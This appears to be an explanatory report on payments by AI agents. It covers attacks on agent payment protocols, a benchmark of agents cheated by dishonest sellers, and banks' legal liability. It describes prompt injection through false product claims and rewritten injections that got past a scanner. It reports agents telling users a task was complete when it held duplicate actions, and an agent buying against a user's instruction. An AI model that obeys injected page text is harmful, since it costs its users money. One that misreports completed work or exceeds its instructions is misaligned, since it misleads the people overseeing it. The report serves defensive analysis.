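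Approval fatigue could weaken this safeguard too, so the question should show both products and the price difference from the saved listing. The rule would also miss a merchant that promotes an inferior product at the lowest price.

A-VIP includes a scanner that searches product descriptions for suspicious text, but only as a secondary measure. When other language models rewrote the Branded Whisper instructions to get past the scanner, it missed them 79% of the time. In a test designed to be difficult, the scanner also blocked 12% of harmless text.

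### Bounding a purchase or judging it

One fair reply to both studies is that a payment protocol need not decide whether a purchase is wise. A card network doesn't check whether a shop lied about its stock, and human shoppers also fall for such lies. AP2's designers acknowledged that agents would be vulnerable, and aimed to limit the damage and leave proof of what happened. The problem also exists outside AP2. When Louck and colleagues tried Selection Whisper on two unrelated systems for running agents, it succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on one and 29 of 30 on the other. Without the false claim, neither system chose the costlier product in any of 30 trials.

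The reply is convincing when an agent overpays slightly within a limit the user signed, but not for Vault Whisper, which exposed other customers' data, or for a sample agent that came without limits. A protocol that relies on limits to contain a tricked agent should make the limits hard to leave out.

AP2's documentation also presents signed mandates as the answer to agents that misread a request or invent product details. A signature is reasonable evidence that the user wanted the order if they were present and read it, but if they were away, it shows only that they accepted certain limits. In that case the agent chooses the product and signs for it, so a mistaken order also carries a valid signature.

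How useful the signed records are in a dispute depends on what went wrong. If a merchant charged more than the agreed total, the user could prove it from the order and the receipt. The user would have a weaker case if the agent acted on a lie about stock, because the purchase fits the mandate and the mandates do not preserve the product description. The saved listing that A-VIP uses would help here if it included the description as well as the price. Banks' rules and the law determine who finally pays.

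Google and Mastercard have also developed Verifiable Intent, a standard for a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorized an agent to take. Mastercard published it in March 2026, and it has since gone to the FIDO Alliance along with AP2. Louck and colleagues point out that it proves afterward what the user authorized but does not prevent a bad purchase.

The FIDO Alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by agents need verifiable human authorization and limits. The alliance's working groups could strengthen AP2 considerably by requiring every open Payment Mandate to set a maximum amount and requiring the credential provider to count how often the agent uses the mandate. Both are currently optional.

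Neither change would protect the concert-goer from a smaller loss. If the box office falsely claimed that the rear seats had sold out, the agent could buy two balcony seats for 195 dollars instead of two rear seats for 135. The tickets, payee, amount and date would be within the limits, and A-VIP would not ask for confirmation because the concert-goer had set a budget. The concert-goer could prevent this by listing only rear seats or lowering the maximum to 140 dollars, but then the agent would buy nothing if the rear seats really had sold out. A 60-dollar loss is minor for one person, but the same false claim could mislead every agent that reads the page. If it misled 10,000 of them, the box office would take an extra 600,000 dollars through correctly signed payments.

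## Losses inside the limits: the Agent Money Benchmark

An agent can waste money without breaking any rule about payees or amounts. It might pay an approved seller twice for the same file, or accept an inflated price that still fits the budget. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) measured how often 12 models made such mistakes when they bought data with real money.

The agents paid through x402, a protocol for charging for individual web requests. An agent requests a file, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent then signs a payment and repeats the request. A payment service verifies and submits the payment, and the server sends the file. Most x402 purchases are too small for anyone to approve one by one. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days, worth about $44.1 million, or an average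 of 32 cents each.

### Eighty tasks with simulated sellers

Chen and colleagues at the company BlockRun gave each model the same 80 payment tasks and one attempt at each, for 960 runs in all. In one task, the agent had to calculate the combined market value of two companies, which required buying share-price data and filings for both. The client set a budget of a few cents, and the agent chose the sellers and submitted an expense report. The sellers were simulated, but the agents paid them in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on the Solana blockchain.

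Of the 80 tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation and accounting, 27 tested buying within a budget, and 26 tested dealing with dishonest sellers. A dishonest seller might quote more than its listed price, demand a second payment for the same item, deliver the wrong data or imitate another seller. After each run, ordinary code compared the payments on the blockchain with the quotes, the deliveries and the expense report.

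All the simulated sellers received their money at one wallet address, so an allowlist of addresses would have approved every payment to them. A company faces a similar problem when its agent buys from many sellers through one marketplace.

### How the models did

All 12 models passed the two-company valuation, making the same four purchases for $0.030. Across all tasks, 175 of the 960 runs failed, and 119 of those contained a payment or budget error. Chen and colleagues assigned each failed run one main cause.

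| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 55 |
| Payment above the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Wrong or untraceable data, or a failed delivery reported as received | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Unfinished task | 8 |

Agents paid in 52 of 108 cases when a seller demanded a second payment for data they had already bought. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price. They could have looked up the listed price and their own past purchases before paying.

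Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one task and made no payment or budget errors, though Fable and Gemini each accepted one wrong delivery. GPT-6 Luna passed only 2 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of those 26, so staying within budget did not protect it from being cheated. Sonnet paid all nine repeat charges that sellers demanded, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine that it faced.

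### One filing sheet, two payments

One task shows why a cap misses this kind of error. The agent had $0.024 to spend on data for valuing three companies and working out the profit on three bets. Opus and Sonnet each made 12 purchases at $0.001 and had $0.012 left. A seller called hoagoa-hub then asked each of them to pay again for a filing sheet.

Opus refused and bought the sheet from another seller for $0.010, bringing its total to $0.022. Sonnet paid hoagoa-hub another $0.001, for a total of $0.013. Both totals were within budget, but Chen and colleagues marked Sonnet's run as a failure because of the duplicate payment.

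Sonnet spent $0.009 less than Opus. Since Opus needed another copy, hoagoa-hub had probably taken the first payment without supplying a usable sheet, though the paper doesn't say so. A client who wanted only this answer might prefer Sonnet's choice. But a seller that succeeds once has a reason to ask again. Sonnet's remaining budget would have covered 12 such charges, and after ten it would have spent as much as Opus.

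### Ten thousand purchases a month

Suppose a research firm's agents make 10,000 purchases a month at the average price of 32 cents, for a total of $3,200. Assume that sellers demand a repeat payment after 2% of purchases and quote 50% above the listed price on another 5%, and that the agents give in as often as the 12 models did overall.

| Type of overcharge | Attempts | Successes | Loss per success | Monthly loss |
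|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat payment | 200 | 96 | $0.32 | $31 |
| Inflated price | 500 | 87 | $0.16 | $14 |

The firm loses about $45 a month, or 1.4% of its intended spending. A monthly cap of $4,000 would not prevent any of this loss. If each purchase were $5, the same assumptions would give a loss of about $700.

The 2% and 5% are guesses. Chen and colleagues deliberately put dishonest sellers into the tasks, so their results don't measure how common such sellers are. The average price is also rough, because *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* classifies 21% of the payments as fictitious and 64% as transfers within linked groups of accounts.

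Sellers could also learn which agents pay twice. If they demanded a second payment after every purchase, the firm would lose about $1,540 a month to repeat charges alone. It would then reach its $4,000 cap before the end of the month, and the cap would block legitimate purchases as well as fraudulent ones.

### A ledger of receipts

A small program can catch repeat charges without a language model. Before the wallet signs a payment, the program searches a ledger of the firm's earlier purchases and blocks any second payment to the same seller for the same item.

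The ledger has to record both the seller and the item. Opus's correct purchase was also a second payment for the same filing sheet, so a ledger that recorded only items would have blocked it. The item's description needs a date or version too, since an agent may have good reason to buy today's share price after buying yesterday's. The firm should write these descriptions itself, because a dishonest seller could evade the check by renaming the file.

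Duplicate payments also happen when everyone is honest. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks with such faults and told them to do everything exactly once. The strongest models repeated a timed-out action in 0.5% of runs when an immediate check could show that it had succeeded, but in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way and the check found nothing.

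The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code like the one ScopeGate can require. The agent reuses the key when it retries an action, so that the service acts only once. In Li's tests, accepting keys for every action reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes computing the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and a time window, which ordinary code can do.

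x402 offers an optional extension for this purpose. But the keys protect the firm only against accidental repeats, because a dishonest seller can present its second demand as a new purchase. Services also keep keys for a limited period, as *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out, so a very late retry may go through. The firm's own ledger can cover both cases. The firm should not rely on the agent to report duplicates, since agents in Li's tests reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

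### A comparison with the listed price

The same program can compare each quote with the seller's listed price and refuse anything higher. It should use a copy of the price list that the firm saved earlier, because a seller could raise the listed price just before sending the quote. Legitimate price increases will cause refusals until someone updates the copy. Allowing quotes up to 5% above the list would reduce these refusals, but a dishonest seller could charge the extra 5% every time.

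x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes quotes that carry the seller's signature and state the amount, the payee and an expiry time. The program can use them to reject expired quotes as well. The signature proves that the seller offered this price, but the program still needs the saved list to tell whether the price is inflated.

Duplicate payments and inflated prices were the main cause of 110 of the 175 failures. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test with fixed checks in place, so nobody knows how many of those runs would have succeeded with them. Even if a check blocked a repeat charge, the agent would still have to find the filing sheet elsewhere and might run out of money.

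Fixed checks can also be cheaper than a better model. Including the cost of running the model, a payment task cost an average of 76 cents with Opus and 44 cents with Sonnet. Paying 32 cents more per task makes little sense if it only prevents a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent. However, GPT-6.1 Sol made no payment or budget errors and cost less than either, at an average of 26 cents a task.

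### Payment after delivery

The ledger and the price check don't help when a seller charges the right price once but delivers the wrong file. A basic x402 payment is final, and *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that x402 is not an escrow standard, so if the buyer wants to check the goods first, other software has to hold the money.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) specifies one way to do this. The buyer's money goes into a smart contract, the seller delivers, and an operator then releases the payment. If the operator has not released it by a deadline, the buyer can take it back. The design resembles authorization and capture on a card, except that the seller does not decide when to collect. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured how well it works. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement already in use, in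 which x402 payments enter a shared escrow contract that later pays the provider.

Escrow protects the buyer only if someone checks the delivery properly. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the operator in their design relies on a report from the seller's own order system, which does not prove delivery. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that escrow can work as designed and still release money on an approval backed by little evidence. Similarly, x402's signed receipts record the web address, the payer and the time, but not the contents of the file, so a seller could deliver the wrong file and still issue a valid receipt.

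Sun and colleagues distinguish tasks with a checkable standard from those that require judgement. For the filing sheet, ordinary code could confirm the company's identifier and the quarter and check that a share count was present, but it would need another source to confirm that the count was correct. A written market analysis would need a model or a person to review it.

| Control | What it can stop | Does it need a model? |
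|---|---|---|
| Receipt ledger | Repeat charges from the same seller | No |
| Saved price list and expiry check | Inflated or expired quotes | No |
| Held payment with a fixed test | Missing files, or the wrong company or quarter | No |
| Held payment with a review | Poor analysis or irrelevant results | Yes, unless a person does it |

Sellers need protection too, because a buyer could read the data, reject it and keep the money. A neutral program should run the test, using terms both sides accepted beforehand.

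Mohammadkhani and colleagues intend escrow for larger purchases that buyers often cancel. They consider instant, final payment suitable for small data purchases. For a file costing a tenth of a cent, the firm can pay first, test the file immediately and stop buying from any seller whose file fails. A dishonest seller then gets only one payment, unless it returns under another name.

### Good data, bad decisions

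An agent can also buy the right data at the right price and waste it. Chen and colleagues gave the same models 76 research questions that required live data. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna each paid $0.0075 for the same hourly price data. GLM's answer scored 87 out of 100, while Luna's scored zero because the prices it reported failed a required check.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the models would waste $21 to $71 of every $100 if a client split its spending equally between payment tasks and research. These figures are a poor measure of money lost to sellers because they include the cost of running the model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, spent less than a cent per research question on data and $2.20 on computation. A duplicate charge of $0.001 can also make the entire cost of a run count as waste. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 12 models tested, also did the initial scoring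 of the research answers, though people reviewed them all.

Larger budgets allow larger misjudgments. In an Andon Labs experiment that began on November 30, three models each started five real businesses with 1,000 dollars per business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business selling same-day funeral programmes, which made two sales and lost 503 dollars. The starting capital limited the loss, but checking receipts or prices cannot establish whether customers will want a product.

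### Spending authority based on test scores

Chen and colleagues recommend basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance, with receipt and price checks before payment. The gap between Opus and Sonnet supports testing each model separately, since a company that trusted both because Anthropic made them would have been wrong about Sonnet.

Each model attempted each task only once, so the scores are less precise than they look. Opus refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, but if those encounters were independent, its true rate of paying such charges could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. Similarly, a model with no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks could have a true error rate of up to 3.7%. The budgets were only a few cents, and an agent may behave differently with a 500-dollar invoice.

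BlockRun operates the gateway through which Chen and colleagues ran all 12 models, so it has a commercial interest in how companies choose models for agents that make payments. It has published its results and some example tasks, so others can examine the scoring. But developers can also train new models on these examples, which could raise scores without making the models better at handling unfamiliar tricks.

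Scores also go out of date. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, and Fable 5.2 passed 25. An update can also make a model worse. Louck and colleagues found that a newer Gemini model was easier to mislead with false product claims. By the end of November, Andon Labs was already using GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Chen and colleagues had not tested.

A company can address this by granting authority only to a specific model version. When the provider releases an update, the agent could return to a limit of 20 dollars a day until the new version passes the company's own tests, including some in which simulated versions of its usual sellers repeat charges and inflate quotes. The ledger and the price check should stay on for every version because they do not depend on the model's score.

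## Banks that refuse agents, and who bears the loss

A bank can refuse an agent's payments even if the company using the agent has checked every price and receipt. JPMorgan Chase blocks shopping agents when a customer has given the agent a credit card number, according to PYMNTS. The Wall Street Journal reported the block in November 2026.

### What JPMorgan blocks and what it allows

JPMorgan had already taken a similar position on bank logins. On October 13 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because that was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*). A spokesperson said the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's credentials.

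JPMorgan still supports data sharing that customers authorize through open-banking providers, which pass account information to other companies' apps. Meta's personal agent, Muse, uses one of these providers, Plaid, to read its users' balances, transactions and investments.

Chase customers can also pay through an agent indirectly. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *摩根大通洽谈AI企业，实现个人智能体直接调用银行卡支付* (2026) reports that customers can add a Chase card to a digital wallet such as Stripe's Link, which can give an agent a temporary card. It also reports that customers give agents their card numbers directly, so the block may not catch every attempt.

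There is little public evidence of harm. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents appeared to exceed customers' instructions, but adds that Reuters could not immediately verify it. The bank has reason for concern even if that report is wrong, because an agent that holds a customer's login can do whatever the customer can do online, and a prompt injection could make it use that access to harm the customer.

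Merchants told the Journal that the card networks class Stripe's one-time virtual cards as commercial cards, which cost more to accept. If the block leads customers to use these cards instead of their own card numbers, shops will pay for some of the added security.

### Other banks, and Walmart

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that within a week in October, four large US financial firms took the position that outside agents may see accounts but may not move money on their own. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) names the firms as JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, but Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*, lists the brokerage Charles Schwab instead of Morgan Stanley. Cross adds that Schwab blocks a double-digit number of unauthorized agent logins each week.

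A bank may block agents from logging in to accounts but still let them pay with its cards at a shop's checkout. According to PYMNTS, agents already use cards from Bank of America and Citigroup, both of which are on the lists of firms that restrict account access.

Some banks had raised concerns about shopping agents a month earlier. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) counts six. A summary of a Reuters story on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026), names five: NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One and New Zealand's ASB. The banks warned that an agent might ask for a customer's card details and type them into a shop's website, or steer the customer towards a payment method with weaker consumer protection. They also said customers did not know whom to turn to if something went wrong.

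The six banks want sellers and banks to know when an agent takes part in a purchase, but they did not ask for a ban. They also want more openness about how agents choose products, protection for customers' data, and freedom for shoppers and merchants to choose among AI shopping services.

Walmart admits agents with limits. Cross reports that in October Walmart announced a feature called Agent Profiles, for launch in November. Customers can set a spending cap for an agent or require their own approval before it completes a purchase. These controls can work only if Walmart knows that an agent is shopping. If the agent logs in with the customer's password and uses the ordinary checkout, Walmart may treat it as the customer and apply no agent limits.

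### A borrowed credential and one issued for the agent

Banks face the same problem when a customer gives an agent a login or card number. The agent then acts under the customer's identity, and the bank has to guess who is using it.

| What the agent holds | Can the bank tell it from the customer? | How the customer cuts it off | What else it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank login | Only from clues such as the device or unusual behaviour | Change the password and end open sessions | Statements, personal details, new payees and every linked account |
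| Full card number | Only from similar clues | Replace the card and update every subscription | Any shop that accepts the card, up to the credit limit |
| Read-only data connection | Yes | End the connection | Balances and transactions, but no payments |
| Card or token issued for the agent | Yes | Cancel that credential | Only purchases within its limits |

An agent that runs in the customer's own browser and on their laptop leaves few clues that it is acting. A bank that relies on such clues will miss some agents and may also turn away customers who behave oddly.

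If the agent has its own payment credential, the bank can tell when the agent is paying. If the agent overspends, both the customer and the bank can separate its purchases from the customer's own.

Single-use card numbers also limit the damage when thieves steal card records from a shop. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a criminal campaign in which three open-source AI agents allegedly helped break into at least 27 organizations and take more than 600,000 card records from two of them. An agent looking for bargains might leave the same card number with 30 unfamiliar sellers, and a break-in at any one of them would expose it. If the agent used a new single-use number for each purchase, the thieves would mostly find numbers that no longer work.

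### Who decides which agents may pay

These are good reasons to stop agents from borrowing customers' identities, but they don't justify refusing an agent that identifies itself and carries a limited credential. Once a bank blocks borrowed credentials, it can also choose which agents receive proper ones.

In December, JPMorgan was in talks with leading technology companies about letting their agents pay with Chase cards, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026). The talks fit the bank's security argument, since a direct connection could be safer than a typed card number, but they also fit the suspicion that banks are guarding their position. A company the size of Meta can negotiate with JPMorgan, but a start-up or someone who runs an open-source agent at home probably can't.

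The newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports that some of the banks that block agents are also helping to design Poppy, a standard that Meta is developing with the customer-service company Sierra. Poppy is meant to let an agent tell a business that it is acting for a customer. Identification alone won't settle the dispute, because an agent that identifies itself is also easier to refuse. Developers have a reason to let their agents pass as customers unless agents that identify themselves are given access.

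A bank could answer much of the criticism by publishing its security requirements and admitting any agent that meets them. European law does something similar for human-run services. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a licensed company can start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent. The company must identify itself to the bank each time, and the bank may refuse it only for objective, documented reasons such as fraud. Getting a licence is hard for a small developer, but a regulator sets the conditions, not a competitor or a prospective partner.

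### A shirt the customer did not want

Blocks prevent some bad payments, and the law decides who bears the loss from those that get through. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a blue shirt but not buy it, and the agent orders one for 60 dollars. The agent may have misread the request, or a seller may have planted an instruction on its page.

The easiest remedy is to send the shirt back. In the EU, a consumer who buys online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, though the shop may charge for return postage. The United States has no such general right, so an American customer depends on the shop's returns policy. If the shop refuses, the customer has to rely on the payment rules.

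For credit cards, the main US rule is Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Under its official interpretation, the cardholder owes nothing if someone without authority places an online order using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

The difficulty is that Regulation Z treats use of a card as unauthorized only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority can arise when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that someone may use the card. Under the official interpretation, a cardholder who lends a card to a relative or colleague to make purchases has to pay even if the borrower spends more than agreed, unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that the borrower could no longer use the card.

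How the agent got the card number therefore matters. If the customer provided it last month for buying groceries, the shirt looks like a purchase by someone who borrowed the card and exceeded the owner's permission, and the customer probably bears the 60-dollar loss. The customer has a better case if the agent never had permission to buy anything and found the number saved in a browser. Keeping the shirt would weaken the customer's claim in both situations, because the customer would have benefited from the purchase.

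### The exception for shared debit cards and logins

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer whose debit card is lost or stolen is liable for at most 50 dollars if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and for up to 500 dollars if they wait longer. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement can lose everything the thief takes after that deadline.

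None of these limits applies if the customer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made the transfer, because Regulation E does not treat that transfer as unauthorized. The official interpretation makes the customer "fully liable" when that person exceeds the authority given. CBA, a trade group for US consumer banks, applies this to agents and warns that "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make". Banks benefit from that reading, but it follows the wording closely. Under it, a customer who gave the agent a debit card number would have to pay for the shirt, whatever the instruction was.

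The exception ends only when the customer tells the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorized. Deleting the agent's app, or revoking its access through the company that made it, may not be enough.

Courts have not yet decided how the exception applies to an AI agent. Both regulations define a person as a human being or an organization, and a language model is neither. A customer could argue that the exception covers only transfers by a person, not by software. But a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the customer started it. If the agent is just a tool, a court might treat the shirt as the customer's own purchase, in which case the transfer would not be unauthorized.

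A court might instead treat the company that operates the agent as the person who received the card. That would be easier to argue for an agent that runs on the company's servers than for an open-source one that runs on the customer's laptop. Under that reading, the exception would apply again, since the customer gave the card to that company.

Regulation E still protects a customer if a thief obtains the card or code by fraud. If a prompt injection makes the agent send the customer's debit card number to a thief, who then spends 800 dollars, the customer can argue that the thief obtained the number by fraud and without permission. If the injection instead makes the agent pay the thief 800 dollars directly, the bank can rely on the exception, because the agent had the number with the customer's permission. The loss is the same, but the customer may recover it only in the first case.

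When a customer wins a dispute over a card purchase, the merchant may bear the loss instead of the bank. Cross reports that card-network rules, which were written for human buyers, make merchants liable by default for disputed purchases by agents. The merchant may have done nothing wrong and could not have known about the instruction not to buy. It would also have trouble proving what the customer authorized, unless the purchase came with a signed mandate or a similar record.

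An agent-specific credential can prevent this argument. If the agent had to request a card for this purchase through Link, the customer would see the $60 request and could ignore it.

### When a company's agent sends a wire

Regulation E does not protect businesses. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted, governs wires and most other transfers that a company sends from its bank account.

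Article 4A lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure for checking that payment orders are genuine, such as a code, a call-back or a second approver. If the procedure is "commercially reasonable" and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer normally bears the loss even if nobody authorized the order. A judge decides whether the procedure is reasonable based on the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use.

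Suppose a company asks its agent to get quotes for 300 staff shirts, and the agent instead wires 9,000 dollars to a supplier with the company's payment key. The bank checks the key as agreed and sends the money. The company can recover the payment if it proves that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got in through its own systems. That would be hard to prove, because the company itself connected the agent to the bank. It would also be hard if a thief had tricked the agent with a false invoice, because the thief would have worked through the company's systems.

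In 2010 thieves stole the online banking login of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, and wired $440,000 of its money to Cyprus. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered dual control, which requires a second user to approve each wire, but the company had declined it. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Choice Escrow had to bear the loss, largely because it had declined dual control. A company that turns off its bank's approval step so that an agent can pay faster may be taking on the same risk.

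Banks do not always win. In 2012, another federal appeals court found in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* that a bank's procedure was commercially unreasonable. The bank asked its customer security questions on almost every transfer, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. It also failed to act when its system flagged the thieves' transfers as high-risk. Neither case involved an AI agent, but a bank that offers connections for agents could face similar questions about whether its checks are suitable for agents.

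Article 4A also gives a company a reason to give its bank an agent's limits in writing. To shift the loss to the customer, the bank must show that it complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting the orders it may accept. If the company had instructed the bank to send wires only to listed suppliers and only up to 5,000 dollars, the 9,000-dollar wire would have broken both limits, and the bank would probably have to refund it. The same limits in the agent's prompt would give the company no claim against the bank. The company should get the bank's agreement first, because a bank need not follow an instruction that conflicts with its contract.

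Regulation Z limits a company's liability for unauthorized use of its credit cards, but a business with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give up that protection. A company should check its card contract before issuing cards to many agents.

### Europe's rule on payee and amount

European law requires something close to the approval screens that would have helped Citibank. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a customer who starts an online payment normally has to prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have, and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

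The technical standards under the directive tie that proof to the payment. The bank must make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

In the shirt case, the agent would enter the card number, and the customer's phone would then show a request to pay 60 euros to a shop the customer had not chosen. If the customer declined, no money would move. This protection fails if the agent controls the phone or can read the code the bank sends.

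The rule also has exemptions. A bank may skip the check for online payments of up to 30 euros, until earlier exempt payments total more than 100 euros or number more than five, depending on which limit the bank uses. It may also skip the check for payees the customer has marked as trusted, and for payments of up to 500 euros that it judges low-risk, if its fraud rate is low enough. A payment for a 25-euro shirt could therefore go through without the customer seeing anything.

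If the bank did not require the check, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. The main question is then whether the payment was unauthorized, as it is in the United States. Under European law, that depends on whether the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. A customer who told the agent not to buy can argue that they gave no such consent. The bank might answer that the customer consented by setting up an agent with the power to pay. If the bank did run the check, it might also argue that the customer was grossly negligent in handing over security codes. Gross negligence can make the customer liable for the whole loss. How courts will treat either argument when an AI agent is involved is unsettled.

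The rule fits purchases with the customer present better than unattended ones. A person who allows an agent to spend up to 200 euros at any of five shops has not yet approved a specific payee and amount. Either the agent has to ask the person for approval, or the payment has to qualify for an exemption.

The EU is replacing these rules. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation on November 27, 2025. Among other changes, it would make banks refund consumers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. Its main obligations apply only after formal adoption and a transition period, so the existing directive still governs payments. The new refund might not help when a fraudster deceives an agent, especially if the fraudster posed as a shop rather than the bank.

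### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a bill in the US Senate, would address access directly. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending there. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

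The bill would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an AI agent to act for them "on the same terms as a user". Platforms would have to provide an interface for agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Companies that offer agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that break the rules. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) presents the bill as a way to let people change agents without losing access to the services they use.

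The U.S. Senate's discussion draft from June would still let a platform set security standards, refuse unregistered agents, and revoke access for an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. A platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the agent's provider a proposed 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could then appeal. These rules would make it harder for a platform to use security as an excuse for keeping out a competitor.

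The bill might not force JPMorgan to change much. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill provides for agents to use a separate access channel and does not address agents that control a browser and act as the user. A bank could therefore keep blocking logins with shared passwords as long as it offered agents another means of access.

The bill's reach over banks is also unclear. The June draft covers services with more than 50 million US customers and lists personal finance among them, so a large bank's app could qualify. It also requires the FTC to coordinate its regulations with two bank regulators. But the law that created the FTC exempts banks from most of the agency's authority, and the draft overrides only the similar exemption for telephone companies and other common carriers.

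Agents would owe their users duties that no contract could waive. They would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care, avoid foreseeable harm and keep records that the user can see. An agent that bought a shirt after being told not to would breach the duty to follow directions, and its records should make the breach easy to prove.

However, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate losses among customers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent acts without authority. The bill only sets up a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, and it mentions harm to businesses and the government but not to consumers. The FTC could fine the agent's provider or remove it from the register for repeated breaches. The customer who wanted the 60 dollars back would still have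 to return the shirt or rely on existing card rules.
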